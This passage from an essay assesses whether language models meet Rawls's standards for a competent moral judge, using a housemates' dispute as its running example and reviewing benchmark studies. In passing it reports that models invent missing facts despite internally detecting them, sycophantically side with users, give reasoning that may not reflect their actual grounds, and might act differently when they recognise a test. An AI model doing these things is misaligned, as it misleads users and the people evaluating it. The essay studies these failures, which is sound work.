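| Checked consistency across similar or repeated cases | 28 |
| Tested whether the model weighed the morally relevant features | 23 |
| Assessed whether verdicts were reasonable, without requiring one particular answer | 10 |
| Tested whether the model could tell that it needed more information | 3 |
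| Gave the model raw information to search for relevant details | 1 |

So three quarters of the papers measured the same sort of thing as Delphi's score, although the reference answers sometimes came from experts. Snoswell and colleagues object to this for a different reason from Rawls's, arguing that reasonable people can disagree about many moral questions, so there is often no single correct answer to compare with. They would prefer to assess whether a verdict is reasonable, meaning within acceptable moral limits. For Rawls, reasonableness is a trait of the judge, shown by how the judge handles evidence and bias, so even the ten papers that assessed whether verdicts were reasonable did not test his trait.

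The last two rows of the table concern factual knowledge. Rawls's judge has to find out the facts of each case, but nearly all the studies gave models a written scenario with the important facts already picked out, a practice that Snoswell and colleagues call "moral packaging". An account of the housemates that lists both timetables, the terms of the lease and the price of a practice room supplies much of what the judge should have to find out. A violinist who asked a chatbot for advice would more likely complain that her housemate won't let her practise, and might not mention that he works nights, so a good judge would ask why he objects. Only three papers tested for anything like this, probably because most experiments allow the model a single reply.

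Rawls also wants actual conflicts, preferably ordinary ones. Only 14 papers used cases from real life, while 37 used artificial dilemmas such as the trolley problem, in which someone must decide whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of several. Rawls set these requirements for the judgments he used as data, and researchers may have good reasons to test judges on invented cases. But examiners can learn little from trolley problems about how a model handles the conflicts people actually bring to it.

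### Two experiments that change the case

Two experiments from 2026 follow the better method, changing one part of a case and measuring how the answer changes. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, started with 302 dilemmas in which a model must either keep a moral rule or break it. In one, a gang has taken hostages, and only killing its leader will save them. Sauter and Schirmer wrote up to three variations of each dilemma:

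- a consequentialist version, which spells out the benefit of breaking the rule;
- an emotional version, which vividly describes the suffering that breaking it would relieve, for example by mentioning "terrified screams";
- a relational version, which replaces strangers with people close to the person deciding, such as family.

The study tested 22 models and gave each model every version 60 times, using three forms of question and both orders of the two options. Averaging across these forms and orders reduces the kind of formatting effect that Oh and Demberg found. In the original dilemmas, 19 of the 22 models usually kept the rule. The variations made nearly all the models more willing to break it, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. Models that kept the rule more firmly in the original dilemmas shifted about as much as the others.

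Sauter and Schirmer also surveyed 132 people about 20 of the dilemmas. The relational version shifted people's answers most, by 12.2 percentage points, followed by the emotional version at 10.5 and the consequentialist at 8.3. Most models responded most strongly to the consequentialist version. Agreement with people on the original dilemmas poorly predicted whether a model changed its answers where people changed theirs. GPT-4o mini agreed with the survey on 65 per cent of the original dilemmas and OpenHermes, a small open model, on only 35 per cent, yet OpenHermes followed people's shifts more closely in the consequentialist and emotional versions. Twenty dilemmas are too few for precise comparisons between models, but the result illustrates that a score for matching people's verdicts may not show what a model's verdicts depend on.

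The people in the survey shouldn't be treated as the new standard, because nobody had checked whether they were competent judges either. A change in the verdict is also hard to interpret. The outcome stays the same in the emotional version, so someone who changes their mind after reading about the screams may have properly imagined the hostages' suffering for the first time, as Rawls's imagination test requires, or the description may have distracted them from the interests on the other side. The relational version gives the person deciding a stake in the outcome, which Rawls does not allow a judge to have. The experiment establishes that context affects models' answers, but not whether it does so for good reasons.

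The other experiment compared models' answers about what is right with their answers about what they would do. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) describes someone who witnesses a fraud, burglary or assault by a stranger, acquaintance, friend or relative. Each crime has four levels of severity. The researchers asked six models whether it is right to report the crime, whether people do report it, and whether the model itself would. With different wordings, this came to 1,296 prompts, which they ran three times.

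On average, the models answered in more than 90 per cent of cases that reporting was right and that they would do it. They predicted that people would report only about half the time, and less often when the offender was close to the witness. Their explanations mentioned loyalty more when they predicted what people would do, but they used much the same moral vocabulary for their own decisions as for what was right.

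*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* calls this an inconsistency and suggests that the models follow rigid rules despite their knowledge of social life. That seems too strong, because a person can, without contradiction, expect many people to protect a brother who has committed burglary, believe that they should report him, and intend to report their own brother. The results raise a different doubt, about the models' sympathetic knowledge. The models' predictions show that they can describe what loyalty means to people, but their verdicts hardly changed with the relationship. They may have weighed the family tie and decided that the crime mattered more, or they may have applied a rule about reporting crimes without considering the tie at all. We can't tell which from answers that are nearly always "yes".

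The human data do not help much, because the four annotators who looked at 80 of the cases were asked whether each crime *should* be reported, so their answers cannot confirm the models' predictions of what people do. The third question also has a limit that matters to the capacity view, because a model that says it would report a crime has stated an intention that nobody has observed it act on. Snoswell and colleagues say that current models' moral understanding far exceeds their moral behaviour. If so, someone who wants to know what a model would do should give it a task in which it can act. For example, the violinist could ask a model to draw up the household's weekly timetable, and an observer could check whether it left the laundry worker any time to sleep.

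### Whether the causes of a judgment matter

Haas and co-authors want to know what a model's answers depend on. But Rawls says the actual causes of competent judges' judgments are "irrelevant" to his method, and the considered judgments it uses come without reasons. On a quick reading, he would not care whether the model had weighed the laundry worker's sleep or copied a common opinion about noise.

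But Rawls makes this remark about a later stage of his method, when the philosopher already has the judgments of competent judges and is looking for principles that would lead to the same verdicts. Those principles need not describe how the judges reached their verdicts. Rawls cares more about how people reach judgments when he chooses the judges, since he requires them to look for reasons on each side, allow for their own biases and give every interest careful attention. And when a principle leads people to give up a judgment they had trusted, he hopes to find that a factual mistake or a narrow bias had caused that judgment.

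The two positions are mostly compatible. Rawls sets aside where a judgment ultimately comes from, while Haas and co-authors ask whether the answer depends on the facts and interests in the case, which any competent judge must consider. They differ about explanations. Haas and co-authors hope that tests of competence will build public trust by showing how and why a model responds as it does, whereas a judge in Rawls's sense may be unable to state the principle behind a sound verdict.

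Haas and co-authors' standard could still break Rawls's rule against circularity, because whoever decides which considerations are relevant could build a favoured principle into that choice. Examiners can largely avoid this if they check whether a model responds to each person's interest but don't prescribe how much weight that interest should have. When people dispute whether a detail is relevant, as with family ties, examiners can record the model's response without marking it right or wrong.

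A test that satisfied Rawls as well as Haas and co-authors might use new quarrels like the housemates', with the facts scattered through a long exchange of messages. The examiners would change one detail at a time. Moving the audition from three weeks away to six months away makes the violinist's claim less urgent, so it should not make a model favour her more. Swapping the housemates' names, or the order in which they state their cases, should make no difference. The examiners would not need to agree on who should win. Nor would they have to trust the model's own explanation, because if they changed only the audition date and the verdict changed, the date must have affected it. To find out whether the model's responses were reliable, they would need many such quarrels, including some in which the model had to act.

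A model might recognise the test and behave differently elsewhere, a complication that Howells-Whitaker and Lazar set aside. Evidence from inside the network could help, although Rawls never asked for anything similar from people. Sauter and Schirmer found a pattern in models' internal activity that they could strengthen or weaken to make context affect the verdicts more or less. This does not show whether the pattern represents the hostages' suffering or only the dramatic language that usually accompanies suffering. Researchers could test this by describing the same suffering in flat words and something trivial in dramatic ones, then checking which description activates the pattern.

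## Testing intelligence and factual knowledge

Rawls sets a lower bar for intelligence than for the other three traits, requiring only a normal amount of what intelligence tests try to measure. Factual knowledge covers both the world in general and the particular case. Models do well on much of this, but some of their highest scores may not mean what they would for a person. Models seem weakest at finding out the facts of a case when nobody has provided them.

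### Scores on an intelligence test

Psychologists most often test adults' intelligence with the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, a set of short subtests on words, memory and pictures. Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues (2026), in *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models*, gave an adapted version to six models from 2024. They turned the questions into written or illustrated prompts and left out the subtests that require a pencil, so the models have no overall IQ. Clinical psychologists marked the answers by the usual rules and compared them with human norms. The table gives percentiles for three of the six models, where 50 is the human median.

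| Subtest | What it asks for | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | General knowledge | >99.9 | >99.9 | >99.9 |
| Comprehension | Everyday practices and social rules | >99.9 | >99.9 | >99.9 |
| Vocabulary | Meanings of words | 98 | 9 | >99.9 |
| Digit Span | Repeating and reordering digits | >99.9 | >99.9 | >99.9 |
| Arithmetic | Sums told as stories | >99.9 | 95 | 99 |
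| Matrix Reasoning | Completing a visual pattern | 0.1 | 0.1 | 25 |
| Figure Weights | Balancing pictured scales | 9 | 0.4 | 50 |
| Picture Completion | Spotting what a picture lacks | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The other three models had similar profiles. GPT-4 Turbo scored 136 for verbal comprehension and 50 for perceptual reasoning, on scales with a human average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. If a person's scores differed by almost six standard deviations, a clinician would probably suspect a problem with the person's eyesight or with the test.

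These models are old, so Galatzer-Levy and colleagues also wrote nine harder subtests and gave them to six Gemini models, ending with Gemini 3.1 Pro. One subtest presents algebra problems about balanced scales, once in words and once in pictures. Gemini 1.5 Flash solved 46 per cent of the problems in words and 31 per cent of those in pictures, while Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 97 per cent of each. Scores rose from 29 to 80 per cent for completing patterns and from 53 to 80 per cent for spotting missing parts of pictures.

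Galatzer-Levy and colleagues conclude that models' ability to organise what they see has hardly improved, and that this may reflect a limit in their design. Their figures do not support this well, because scores on picture algebra caught up completely and most of the improvement in spotting missing parts came with the last three models. The researchers scaled the new subtests against other models rather than against people, so the results cannot show whether a score of 80 per cent is normal for a person.

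### When a score means the same thing

Rawls requires the ability that a test score is meant to measure, and a score measures that ability only if the test works the same way for everyone who takes it. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2025) compares giving a human test to a model with strapping a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm. The monitor may show a number, but the number would not mean what it means for a person.

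They state the problem with a standard model of how a trait produces answers:

X<sub>i</sub> = α<sub>i</sub> + λ<sub>i</sub>ξ + ε<sub>i</sub>

X<sub>i</sub> is the score on question i, ξ is the test-taker's true level of the trait, and ε<sub>i</sub> is noise. The loading λ<sub>i</sub> is how strongly the trait affects the score, and α<sub>i</sub> is what someone would score on average with the trait at zero. A test has *measurement invariance* for a group g if, at any given level of the trait, members of the group have the same distribution of scores as everyone else:

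F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

If this fails, two test-takers with equal ability can get different scores because they belong to different groups, so their scores cannot be used to compare their abilities.

A high Digit Span score might not indicate the same ability in a model as in a person. A person who hears nine digits and repeats them backwards has to hold them in memory, and people who can do this tend to do well at other tasks that need memory. A language model receives the digits as text and can refer back to them throughout its reply, so it may need little more than accurate copying. In the equation, α would be high and λ low for models. A perfect score would then be weak evidence that a model could avoid mixing up the housemates' two timetables during an hour of argument.

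To check for invariance, researchers estimate the loadings separately from many people's answers and many models' answers, then compare them. The clearest failures so far come from personality questionnaires, many of which include pairs of opposite statements, such as "I am talkative" and "I tend to be quiet". People who agree with one usually disagree with the other. According to *GYROval* (2026), Meyer and co-authors gave 29 questionnaires to 56 models and found that answers to opposite kinds of statement had correlations of −0.69 to −0.82 in people but +0.61 to +0.81 in models. The models largely agreed with statements regardless of content. Such biases accounted for 81 to 90 per cent of the variation in models' answers and 9 to 16 per cent in people's. In an earlier study, described in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026),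 Dorner and co-authors found that a questionnaire could look reliable by the usual statistics while its answers lacked the structure found in people's.

Intelligence tests are less exposed to this fault, since a model can't solve an arithmetic problem by agreeing with it. There is also some evidence that models that do well on one test tend to do well on others. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023) reports that models' scores on 12 tests all correlated positively, at 0.73 on average. Psychologists find a similar pattern in people and often explain it by a general ability. But training a model on more text with more computing power may raise all its scores at once, so the pattern might only reflect how much training each model had. The scores could also all correlate positively without the tests having equal loadings, which is a much stricter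 condition.

Measurement invariance is a strict standard that tests sometimes fail even between groups of people. *GYROval* cites a dispute over a widely used index of social values, which one analysis found not to be invariant across countries. It would be unreasonable to require perfect invariance only for models. For practical purposes, a high score should predict success at a judge's work equally well for models and for people. Researchers could check this by giving both groups an intelligence test and a large set of ordinary conflicts to resolve. If the test predicted success in people but not in models, a model's score would not count as evidence that it has Rawls's first trait.

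### Problems that a model cannot have seen

Recalling questions and answers also inflates a model's scores, so a good test needs problems that are new to the model. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small game-like environments without instructions. The player has to discover the rules, and what counts as winning, by acting and watching what happens. Suppose a model solved most of these environments on a standard set-up, and nearly all of them after its developer added context management, which is software that controls what the model can still see of its earlier moves.

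The higher score would be hard to explain as recall, although practice on similar games might have helped. The gap between the two scores would raise the question of whether the candidate is the model alone or the model with its context management. Rawls does not stop a judge from taking notes, and a person who needed a notebook to follow a complicated quarrel would be no less competent, so the model and its context management could likewise count as one candidate. But the housemates would then have to consult that combination, because a product without the context management might perform more like the standard set-up. The lower score would not necessarily be below normal either. Even if people between them could solve every environment, we would not know what one normally intelligent person would score.

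### Normal intelligence in an uneven candidate

Rawls could speak of "normal" intelligence because people who are strong in one mental ability tend to be strong in others. The Wechsler results show that a model can be very strong in some abilities and very weak in others, so an average of its best and worst scores would not describe any of its abilities.

Some weaknesses don't matter, however. A blind judge would score zero on Picture Completion, but nobody would think her less able to settle the housemates' quarrel. If the case depended on a floor plan, she would need someone to describe it to her. A model that reads pictures poorly could get the same help if somebody knew about the weakness. Weaknesses are dangerous when nobody expects them. We know roughly what a blind person will find difficult, but it would have been hard to guess in 2024 that a model scoring at the 98th percentile for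 vocabulary would be at the bottom of the human range for completing patterns.

So for a model, Rawls's requirement probably has to mean normal ability at each task the case involves. The housemates' case involves comparing timetables. The laundry worker gets home at seven and sleeps from eight until four, and the violinist teaches from half past four until nine. She can play from seven to eight and from four to half past four without waking him, which is an hour and a half of the four hours she needs. She may also be able to play before seven, while he is still at the laundry, depending on when the lease's ban on evening music ends. A judge who missed these hours would think the conflict worse than it is.

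This ability is easy to test directly. An examiner could write several hundred disputes over shared rooms, cars or childcare, each with a known set of workable arrangements, and count how many of these a model finds and how many impossible ones it proposes. If a model did as well as ordinary people across many such problems, including long and messy ones, there would be little reason to doubt that it has the trait, whatever it scored on Visual Puzzles. Current models would quite likely pass, though the results above do not prove it.

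### What models know about the world

Rawls's standard for general factual knowledge is also low, and models met it some time ago. All six models in the Wechsler study scored above the 99.9th percentile on Information. The lowest score on Comprehension, the subtest closest to Rawls's "usual consequences of common actions", was at the 99th percentile. Gemini 1.5 Flash reached the top of both despite its poor vocabulary score.

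These subtests ask about matters that people have written about many times. A model could answer every question correctly and still fail to combine familiar facts in an unfamiliar case. For example, a judge who knows that tired people make mistakes and that hospital laundries wash sheets at high temperatures must also infer that a tired man working with the hot machinery may get hurt. Examiners could test this ability by describing new situations whose unpublished outcomes they already know, asking what will probably happen, and comparing models' predictions with those of ordinary people.

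They also reveal little about errors. A judge who knows a great deal but invents the rest may be more dangerous than one who knows less and admits it. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on over 35,000 questions that have no proper answer as they stand, some because they rest on a false assumption and others because the facts may have changed since the model's training. A response counted as correct if it admitted ignorance, added a caveat, asked for clarification or pointed out what was wrong with the question. Even the model with the best average score, Qwen 2.5 32B, often gave a definite answer to questions with a false assumption.

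The violinist might ask how to tell her housemate that he has no say over her daytime practice, since the lease bans music only after nine. But that rule does not settle whether four hours of practice is fair to someone who sleeps during the day, or whether noise law restricts it. A model might know all this when asked directly and still help her write the message. None of the models Kirichenko and colleagues tested is current, so it is uncertain how often current models do this. A better test for the trait would use facts that everyday conflicts depend on, such as those about leases, medicines and working hours, and would penalise a confident mistake more than an admission of ignorance.

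### Picking out the facts that matter

Knowing the world is not enough, because a judge also has to see which facts of the particular case bear on it. Kilov and colleagues ran the most direct test of this. Their two experiments are the early work with twelve cases that Lazar describes in his essay. Each used twelve short cases and the same six models: GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3. For each case, a model or person had to do five things:

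1. name up to five morally relevant features;
2. divide 100 points among them by importance;
3. explain why each one matters;
4. recommend an action;
5. say what further information might be relevant.

Nearly 600 people in each experiment then compared the answers in pairs, judging which was better at each of the five tasks.

The first experiment used published cases. One was a psychologist's old story about Heinz, who cannot afford the drug that would save his dying wife. Snoswell and colleagues object to the moral packaging of such cases, which Kilov and colleagues call pre-highlighting. The writer selects the details that matter, describes them in loaded words such as "steal" or "save", and ends the story with an explicit dilemma. Readers also assume that every detail in a short story is relevant, and in these cases they are usually right.

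The second experiment used new cases from an unpublished collection. GPT-4o removed the moral language and added irrelevant detail, and a moral philosopher chose the best twelve. In one, a man called Ethan visits a family that wants to adopt a rescue cat. The story mentions recent rain, a passing train, a wrinkled shirt and barking dogs. It also mentions that the three children are thin, wear threadbare clothes and try to hug him. Ethan reports that the home is unsuitable for a cat and tells his boss what he saw, but she tells him not to tell anyone else. The story never uses the word "neglect", so the reader has to notice that the children may be neglected.

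The table shows how many of the six models the assessors rated significantly better or worse than members of the public.

| Task | Published cases | New cases with irrelevant detail |
|---|---|---|
| Naming relevant features | 4 better | 3 worse |
| Weighing them | 3 better | 2 worse |
| Giving reasons | 1 better | No difference |
| Reaching a conclusion | 1 better | No difference |
| Naming missing information | 4 better | 1 better |

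Kilov and colleagues measured the differences with a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each system a score. If one system's score exceeds another's by β, the probability that an assessor prefers the first is 1/(1 + e<sup>−β</sup>). For naming relevant features in the published cases, GPT-4o had a β of 0.33 against people, so an assessor would prefer its answer about 58 per cent of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's β fell from 0.14 in the first experiment to −0.35 in the second, which lowered the probability from about 53 to 41 per cent. These differences are real but not large, and GPT-4o, o1 and Llama 3.3 did about as well as people in the second experiment too.

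Kilov and colleagues conclude that earlier tests overestimated models by highlighting the relevant details for them. The experiments do not isolate that cause, though it may be the right one. The second set of cases lacked this highlighting, but it was also new, so models may have done worse because they could no longer rely on memory. The assessors also differed, with most living in North America in the first experiment and in Britain in the second. A cleaner experiment would give models each new case twice, once with the relevant details highlighted and once without.

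For each case, Kilov and colleagues compared the models with the best of several people's answers, which is a higher standard than a typical person's answer. This makes the models' results in the first experiment more impressive and their losses in the second less damaging. But professional philosophers did no better than the public, so either training in ethics does not help much with everyday cases, or the assessors could not recognise when it did. If the second explanation is correct, the assessors may also have missed differences between models and people.

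Later evidence is mixed. In Lazar's larger experiment with 1,000 cases, distracting material had little effect on which relevant features models identified. But *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) cites a finding by Shaw and co-authors that irrelevant emotional detail can shift models' moral judgments by more than 30 per cent, even in fairly clear cases. Both findings could be true, because irrelevant details may affect a model's verdict even when it lists the right features. A judge counts as knowing the facts of a case only if it uses the relevant ones in deciding, so a test should vary the irrelevant details and check whether the verdict changes as well as the list.

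### Noticing that facts are missing

The last row of the table shows that no model did significantly worse than people at naming missing information, and several did better. But Kilov and colleagues explicitly asked the models to name it, after they had already recommended an action, so the results don't show whether a model would stop and ask for that information before deciding.

AbstentionBench comes closer to testing that, because its questions don't indicate that information is missing. One example is a question about how much medicine to give a dog, which includes the prescription in milligrams per kilogram but omits her weight. Kirichenko and colleagues also made new questions by taking math and science problems and deleting the information before the final question. Models did well on questions that nobody can answer, but worse on questions that could have been answered with one more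 fact. On a set of medical questions, they almost never declined to answer.

Larger models were hardly better than smaller ones at declining to answer unanswerable questions, and training models to reason at length made them worse. Kirichenko and colleagues found that two reasoning models declined 24 per cent less often on average than versions without this training. The reasoning models often invented the missing information, and some gave a firm answer after expressing doubt in their working. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models' internal states indicate when a problem cannot be solved, but the models fail to tell the user. Instructing models to watch for unanswerable questions reduced the problem but did not remove it.

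If models notice the gap and answer anyway, they have probably learned to finish the task, since training on problems with checkable answers rewards answering and seldom rewards asking a question. Developers may be able to correct this more easily than a failure to notice the gap. Until they do, the result for the housemates is much the same, because a judge who suspects she has heard half the story and rules anyway still doesn't know the facts of the case.

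Models seem to behave the same way in moral cases. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) gave models an explicit option to remain undecided, worded in one version as "I need more information". The models almost never took it, whereas people often hesitate over such dilemmas. The models were not obviously wrong, since somebody has to receive the kidney and more facts may not help. In the housemates' case, however, a few missing facts would clearly help, and the judge can get them by asking.

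### Hearing one side

People who ask a chatbot about a quarrel are usually involved in it. In *What Did They Mean?*, Yuan, Han and colleagues (2026) wrote 24 short accounts of ambiguous situations, such as a supervisor who has turned cold or a friend who hasn't repaid a loan, and gave each one to GPT-4o, Claude Opus and Gemini Flash. Half of the accounts were in the first person, and half described a comparable situation from an outsider's perspective. Only 9 of the 72 responses left the interpretation open.

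The models developed the speaker's own interpretation into a fuller story in 36 per cent of responses to first-person accounts and 19 per cent of responses to outside accounts. The difference was greatest for students and teachers, at four out of nine versus none out of nine. These samples are small, the models date from early 2025, and one person did all the coding. The standard was also strict, since Yuan and colleagues counted a response as closing the question if its advice assumed one interpretation. Their examples include Gemini's suggestion of "a direct, but gentle, conversation" about the unpaid loan, which might be how to find out whether the friend forgot or was avoiding the debt.

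Asking people for their views seems to work better than guessing. *ASIDE* (2026) cites a series of 25 experiments in which people understood someone more accurately after getting that person's own view, but not after being told to imagine it. The experiments concern people, and a model with wide reading might guess better than they do. But it couldn't learn from its reading that a particular man works nights.

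A model can also make the missing view less likely to come up. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that a model that tended to agree with the user mentioned the other person in a conflict less often than a less agreeable model did, and prompted the user to consider that person's perspective much less often. So agreeableness can leave a judge both biased and short of facts. The difference between the two models suggests that developers have some control over how agreeable a model is.

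### What the housemates' judge has to ask

Suppose the violinist writes only that she has an audition in three weeks and that her housemate won't let her practise. A judge cannot ask about everything, and a chatbot that replied with thirty questions would be no use to her. A fact is worth asking for if some likely answer would change the advice. By that standard the judge needs at least the following:

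- **Why he objects, and when he sleeps.** If he merely dislikes the violin, her claim is much stronger than if he works nights.
- **When each of them is at home and free.** Without both timetables the judge cannot find the hour before eight or the half-hour after four. He may also have nights off, and she may have days without teaching.
- **What the lease says.** If its ban on music ends at six in the morning, she has another hour before he gets home.
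- **How far the sound carries.** Practice in the room furthest from his might not wake him.
- **What else is possible, and at what price.** She might be able to afford a practice room for the last week, or to use one where she teaches.
- **What they have already tried.** He may have offered her some mornings, which she has not mentioned.

The judge doesn't need to know which concerto she is playing or how long they have lived together, unless one of them gives a reason why it matters.

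A model depends on other people for almost all of this. It cannot go upstairs and listen, and it will usually hear about the laundry worker's sleep from the person who wants to play while he sleeps. When it can't get a fact, it should not assume the answer that suits her. It can still answer conditionally, advising her to practise in the mornings if he works days and to keep to the free hours if he works nights. Kirichenko and colleagues would count such a reply as recognising that the fact is missing.

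To test whether a model has this half of the trait, examiners could give it only the violinist's first message and let it ask questions. They would keep the other facts in a script and reveal each one only when the model asked for it. They would count how many of the decisive facts the model obtained before giving advice, and compare that count with those of ordinary people who started from the same message. Some messages should already contain everything important, to catch a model that asks questions out of habit. The examiners could also run the test starting with the laundry worker's complaint that his housemate plays all day while he is trying to sleep. If the model asked the right questions, both conversations should end with the same facts, and its advice about the hours of practice should be the same whichever housemate wrote to it.

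## Testing reasonableness

Rawls would call a judge reasonable if she adjusts her opinion as she learns the facts about the housemates, looks for what each side could say, and allows for her own love of music. He would not say the same of a judge who has the same facts but makes up his mind when he first hears the story and uses everything he learns afterwards to defend his opinion. Rawls's four tests of this trait concern evidence, reasons, disagreement and bias, and each needs a different experiment.

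### Revising beliefs as the evidence requires

A reasonable judge decides what to believe by the standards of inductive logic. The usual way to make those standards exact is Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a hypothesis H once some evidence E has come in:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / [P(E | H) × P(H) + P(E | not H) × P(not H)]

Suppose the violinist tells a model that her playing hardly reaches her housemate's bedroom, and the model puts the chance that it wakes him at 30 per cent. She then mentions that his watch, which tracks his sleep, recorded him awake during yesterday's practice. Let the chance of such a record be 80 per cent if the playing wakes him and 20 per cent if it doesn't, since people also wake for other reasons. The rule gives:

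(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.24 / 0.38 ≈ 0.63

The model should now put the probability that the playing wakes him above 50 per cent. An independent record of the same kind from another day would raise it to about 87 per cent. The model would be ignoring the evidence if it stayed near 30 per cent, and giving it too much weight if it jumped to 99 per cent after a single bad day.

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, tested models on similar problems about fictional proteins, which no model could have read about. Each model received the starting probabilities of eight protein classes and the full statistics of six laboratory tests. It chose tests one at a time and stated new probabilities after each result, while a program computed the correct ones. Models that had to answer immediately were badly wrong after only a few results. By the end, they gave the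 true class at least 30 percentage points less probability than an ideal reasoner did.

The results changed when models used reasoning mode, in which they write out their working before answering. Three open models from 2026 then came very close to the correct probabilities whenever an exact formula existed. They set the problem up correctly, and their remaining errors were in arithmetic. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) similarly found that larger and more capable models follow Bayes' rule more closely.

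A judge's probabilities must also be consistent with each other. Suppose a model tells the laundry worker that there is a 60 per cent chance that the playing wakes him, and tells the violinist in another conversation that there is a 50 per cent chance that it doesn't. Someone who bet at those odds would pay £1.10 for two tickets, exactly one of which will pay out £1. Philosophers call such a guaranteed loss a Dutch book, and it shows that the stated probabilities break the laws of probability. Filbry and colleagues looked for Dutch books in three models' answers to 30 sets of related forecasting questions. When they asked each question in a separate conversation, more than half the sets were inconsistent in almost every comparison. Within one conversation, the rate fell to 10 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to a single set for Gemma 4. They infer that models can apply the laws but have no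 lasting record of their estimates. Two housemates who consulted the same chatbot separately might therefore still get estimates that cannot both be right.

None of these tasks was moral, and the protein problems supplied every probability that the rule needs. The housemates' judge would have to estimate for herself how often a night worker wakes for no particular reason. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) came closer to this. It asked six models to estimate each term in the rule, then compared each model's final probability with the one its estimates implied. The material included short stories about whether an action was moral, and predictions about conversations and about what other cultures would accept. The typical gap ranged from about 20 percentage points for GPT-4o mini to 45 for Mistral 7B. These models were small or are now old, so a current model in reasoning mode might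 do much better, but success on the protein problems does not establish that it would.

### Looking for reasons on each side

Rawls's second test is whether a judge looks for reasons for and against each possible course of action. MoReBench, the benchmark Lazar's group used, measures something close to this. Chiu and colleagues collected 1,000 moral scenarios for it. In 59 per cent of them the model advises a person, and in the rest it must decide for itself what to do, for example as a research agent that could bend reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children. Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for good reasoning about these scenarios, at least 20 per scenario, and another expert reviewed each set.

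Each criterion has a weight from +3, for something critically important, to −3, for something critically detrimental. A response earns points equal to the absolute value of the weight if it meets a positive criterion or avoids a negative one. Its score is the points it earns divided by the total available. Suppose the housemates' case had three criteria: noticing that he has to sleep by day (+3), considering a practice room (+2), and advising her to ignore his complaints (−3). A response that noticed his sleep, forgot the practice room and avoided the bad advice would earn 6 points out of 8, or 75 per cent. An empty response would earn 3 out of 8 for avoiding the bad advice. It would score lower on the real benchmark, where fewer than one in ten criteria are negative.

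A language model, GPT-oss-120b, did the marking. In its weakest category, it scored 76 out of 100 for agreement with human experts, on a measure that penalises both missed and wrongly credited criteria, so individual scores contain a good deal of error.

In a check Rawls would have approved of, experts wrote strong arguments for opposite conclusions in 30 scenarios. The two groups of arguments scored almost the same, at 0.53 and 0.55, so the criteria seem to reward the search for reasons regardless of the verdict. Lazar and Zhu were troubled by the lack of a human comparison, and this check provides a small one. Since the experts' careful arguments fell well short of full marks, a competent judge shouldn't need full marks.

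The table shows how 14 models from 2025 did on each of the five dimensions.

| Dimension | What it covers | Share of criteria | Average satisfied | Lowest to highest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying | Finding the relevant considerations | 39% | 52.7% | 32.1–69.1% |
| Clear process | Systematic, well-supported steps | 13% | 53.6% | 32.1–71.0% |
| Logical process | Weighing considerations against each other | 24% | 47.9% | 26.9–65.1% |
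| Helpful outcome | Clarifying the options and what follows from them | 16% | 50.1% | 27.0–71.1% |
| Harmless outcome | Avoiding illegal or harmful advice | 8% | 81.1% | 72.0–85.5% |

The models avoided bad advice much more reliably than they did anything else. They were weakest at weighing considerations against each other. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to see that relying on an AI chess tutor could weaken a student's independent thinking and so harm the student's results in upcoming tournaments. Claude models often listed considerations in a detached way and recommended a compromise without saying what it would involve. The models' scores had almost no relation to their results in mathematics and programming.

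These figures come from the models' working, not their final answers, which makes the models harder to compare. Developers of closed models often release only a summary of the working, which may leave out reasons the model considered. Smaller models often outscored larger ones from the same developer, probably because the smaller models wrote more. Rawls requires a judge to look for reasons but not to write all of them down. When the scores were corrected for length, the largest model scored highest in four of the five families that had several sizes.

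A model may also be better at finding some kinds of reason than others. In a further 150 scenarios, Chiu and colleagues told models to reason using a particular moral theory. Models satisfied about 65 per cent of the criteria for utilitarian and Kantian reasoning, but 58 per cent for virtue ethics, which asks what a person of good character would do, and 57 per cent for contractarianism, which bases morality on agreements that benefit everyone. A judge with this pattern might readily notice how much sleep someone could lose and whether anyone has broken a promise, but be less likely to ask what a considerate housemate would do.

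Every MoReBench scenario presents an explicit dilemma with two options. Rawls's test applies to any moral question a judge meets, even one that nobody has labelled as moral, and it covers every course of action open to her. In the housemates' case, the best answer may be an arrangement that neither of them has suggested. Examiners could test whether a model notices an unlabelled moral question by including the conflict in a request for something else, such as help with a practice schedule, and seeing whether the model brings up the sleeping housemate.

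### Whether the stated reasons produce the verdict

A model could list good reasons that had no influence on its verdict. People may do this too. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt's theory is that most moral judgments come from quick intuitions, and deliberation mainly justifies them afterwards. Saim and Jiang (2026) use this theory as background in *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*

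Chiu and colleagues compared models' scores on their working with their scores on their final answers. The correlation was 0.47 with the correction for length and 0.21 without it, and neither was statistically significant. Even a perfect correlation would show only that models with good working also give good answers, not that the working led to the answers. Chen and co-authors reached the conclusion stated in the title of their 2025 paper, *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, which Chiu and colleagues cite.

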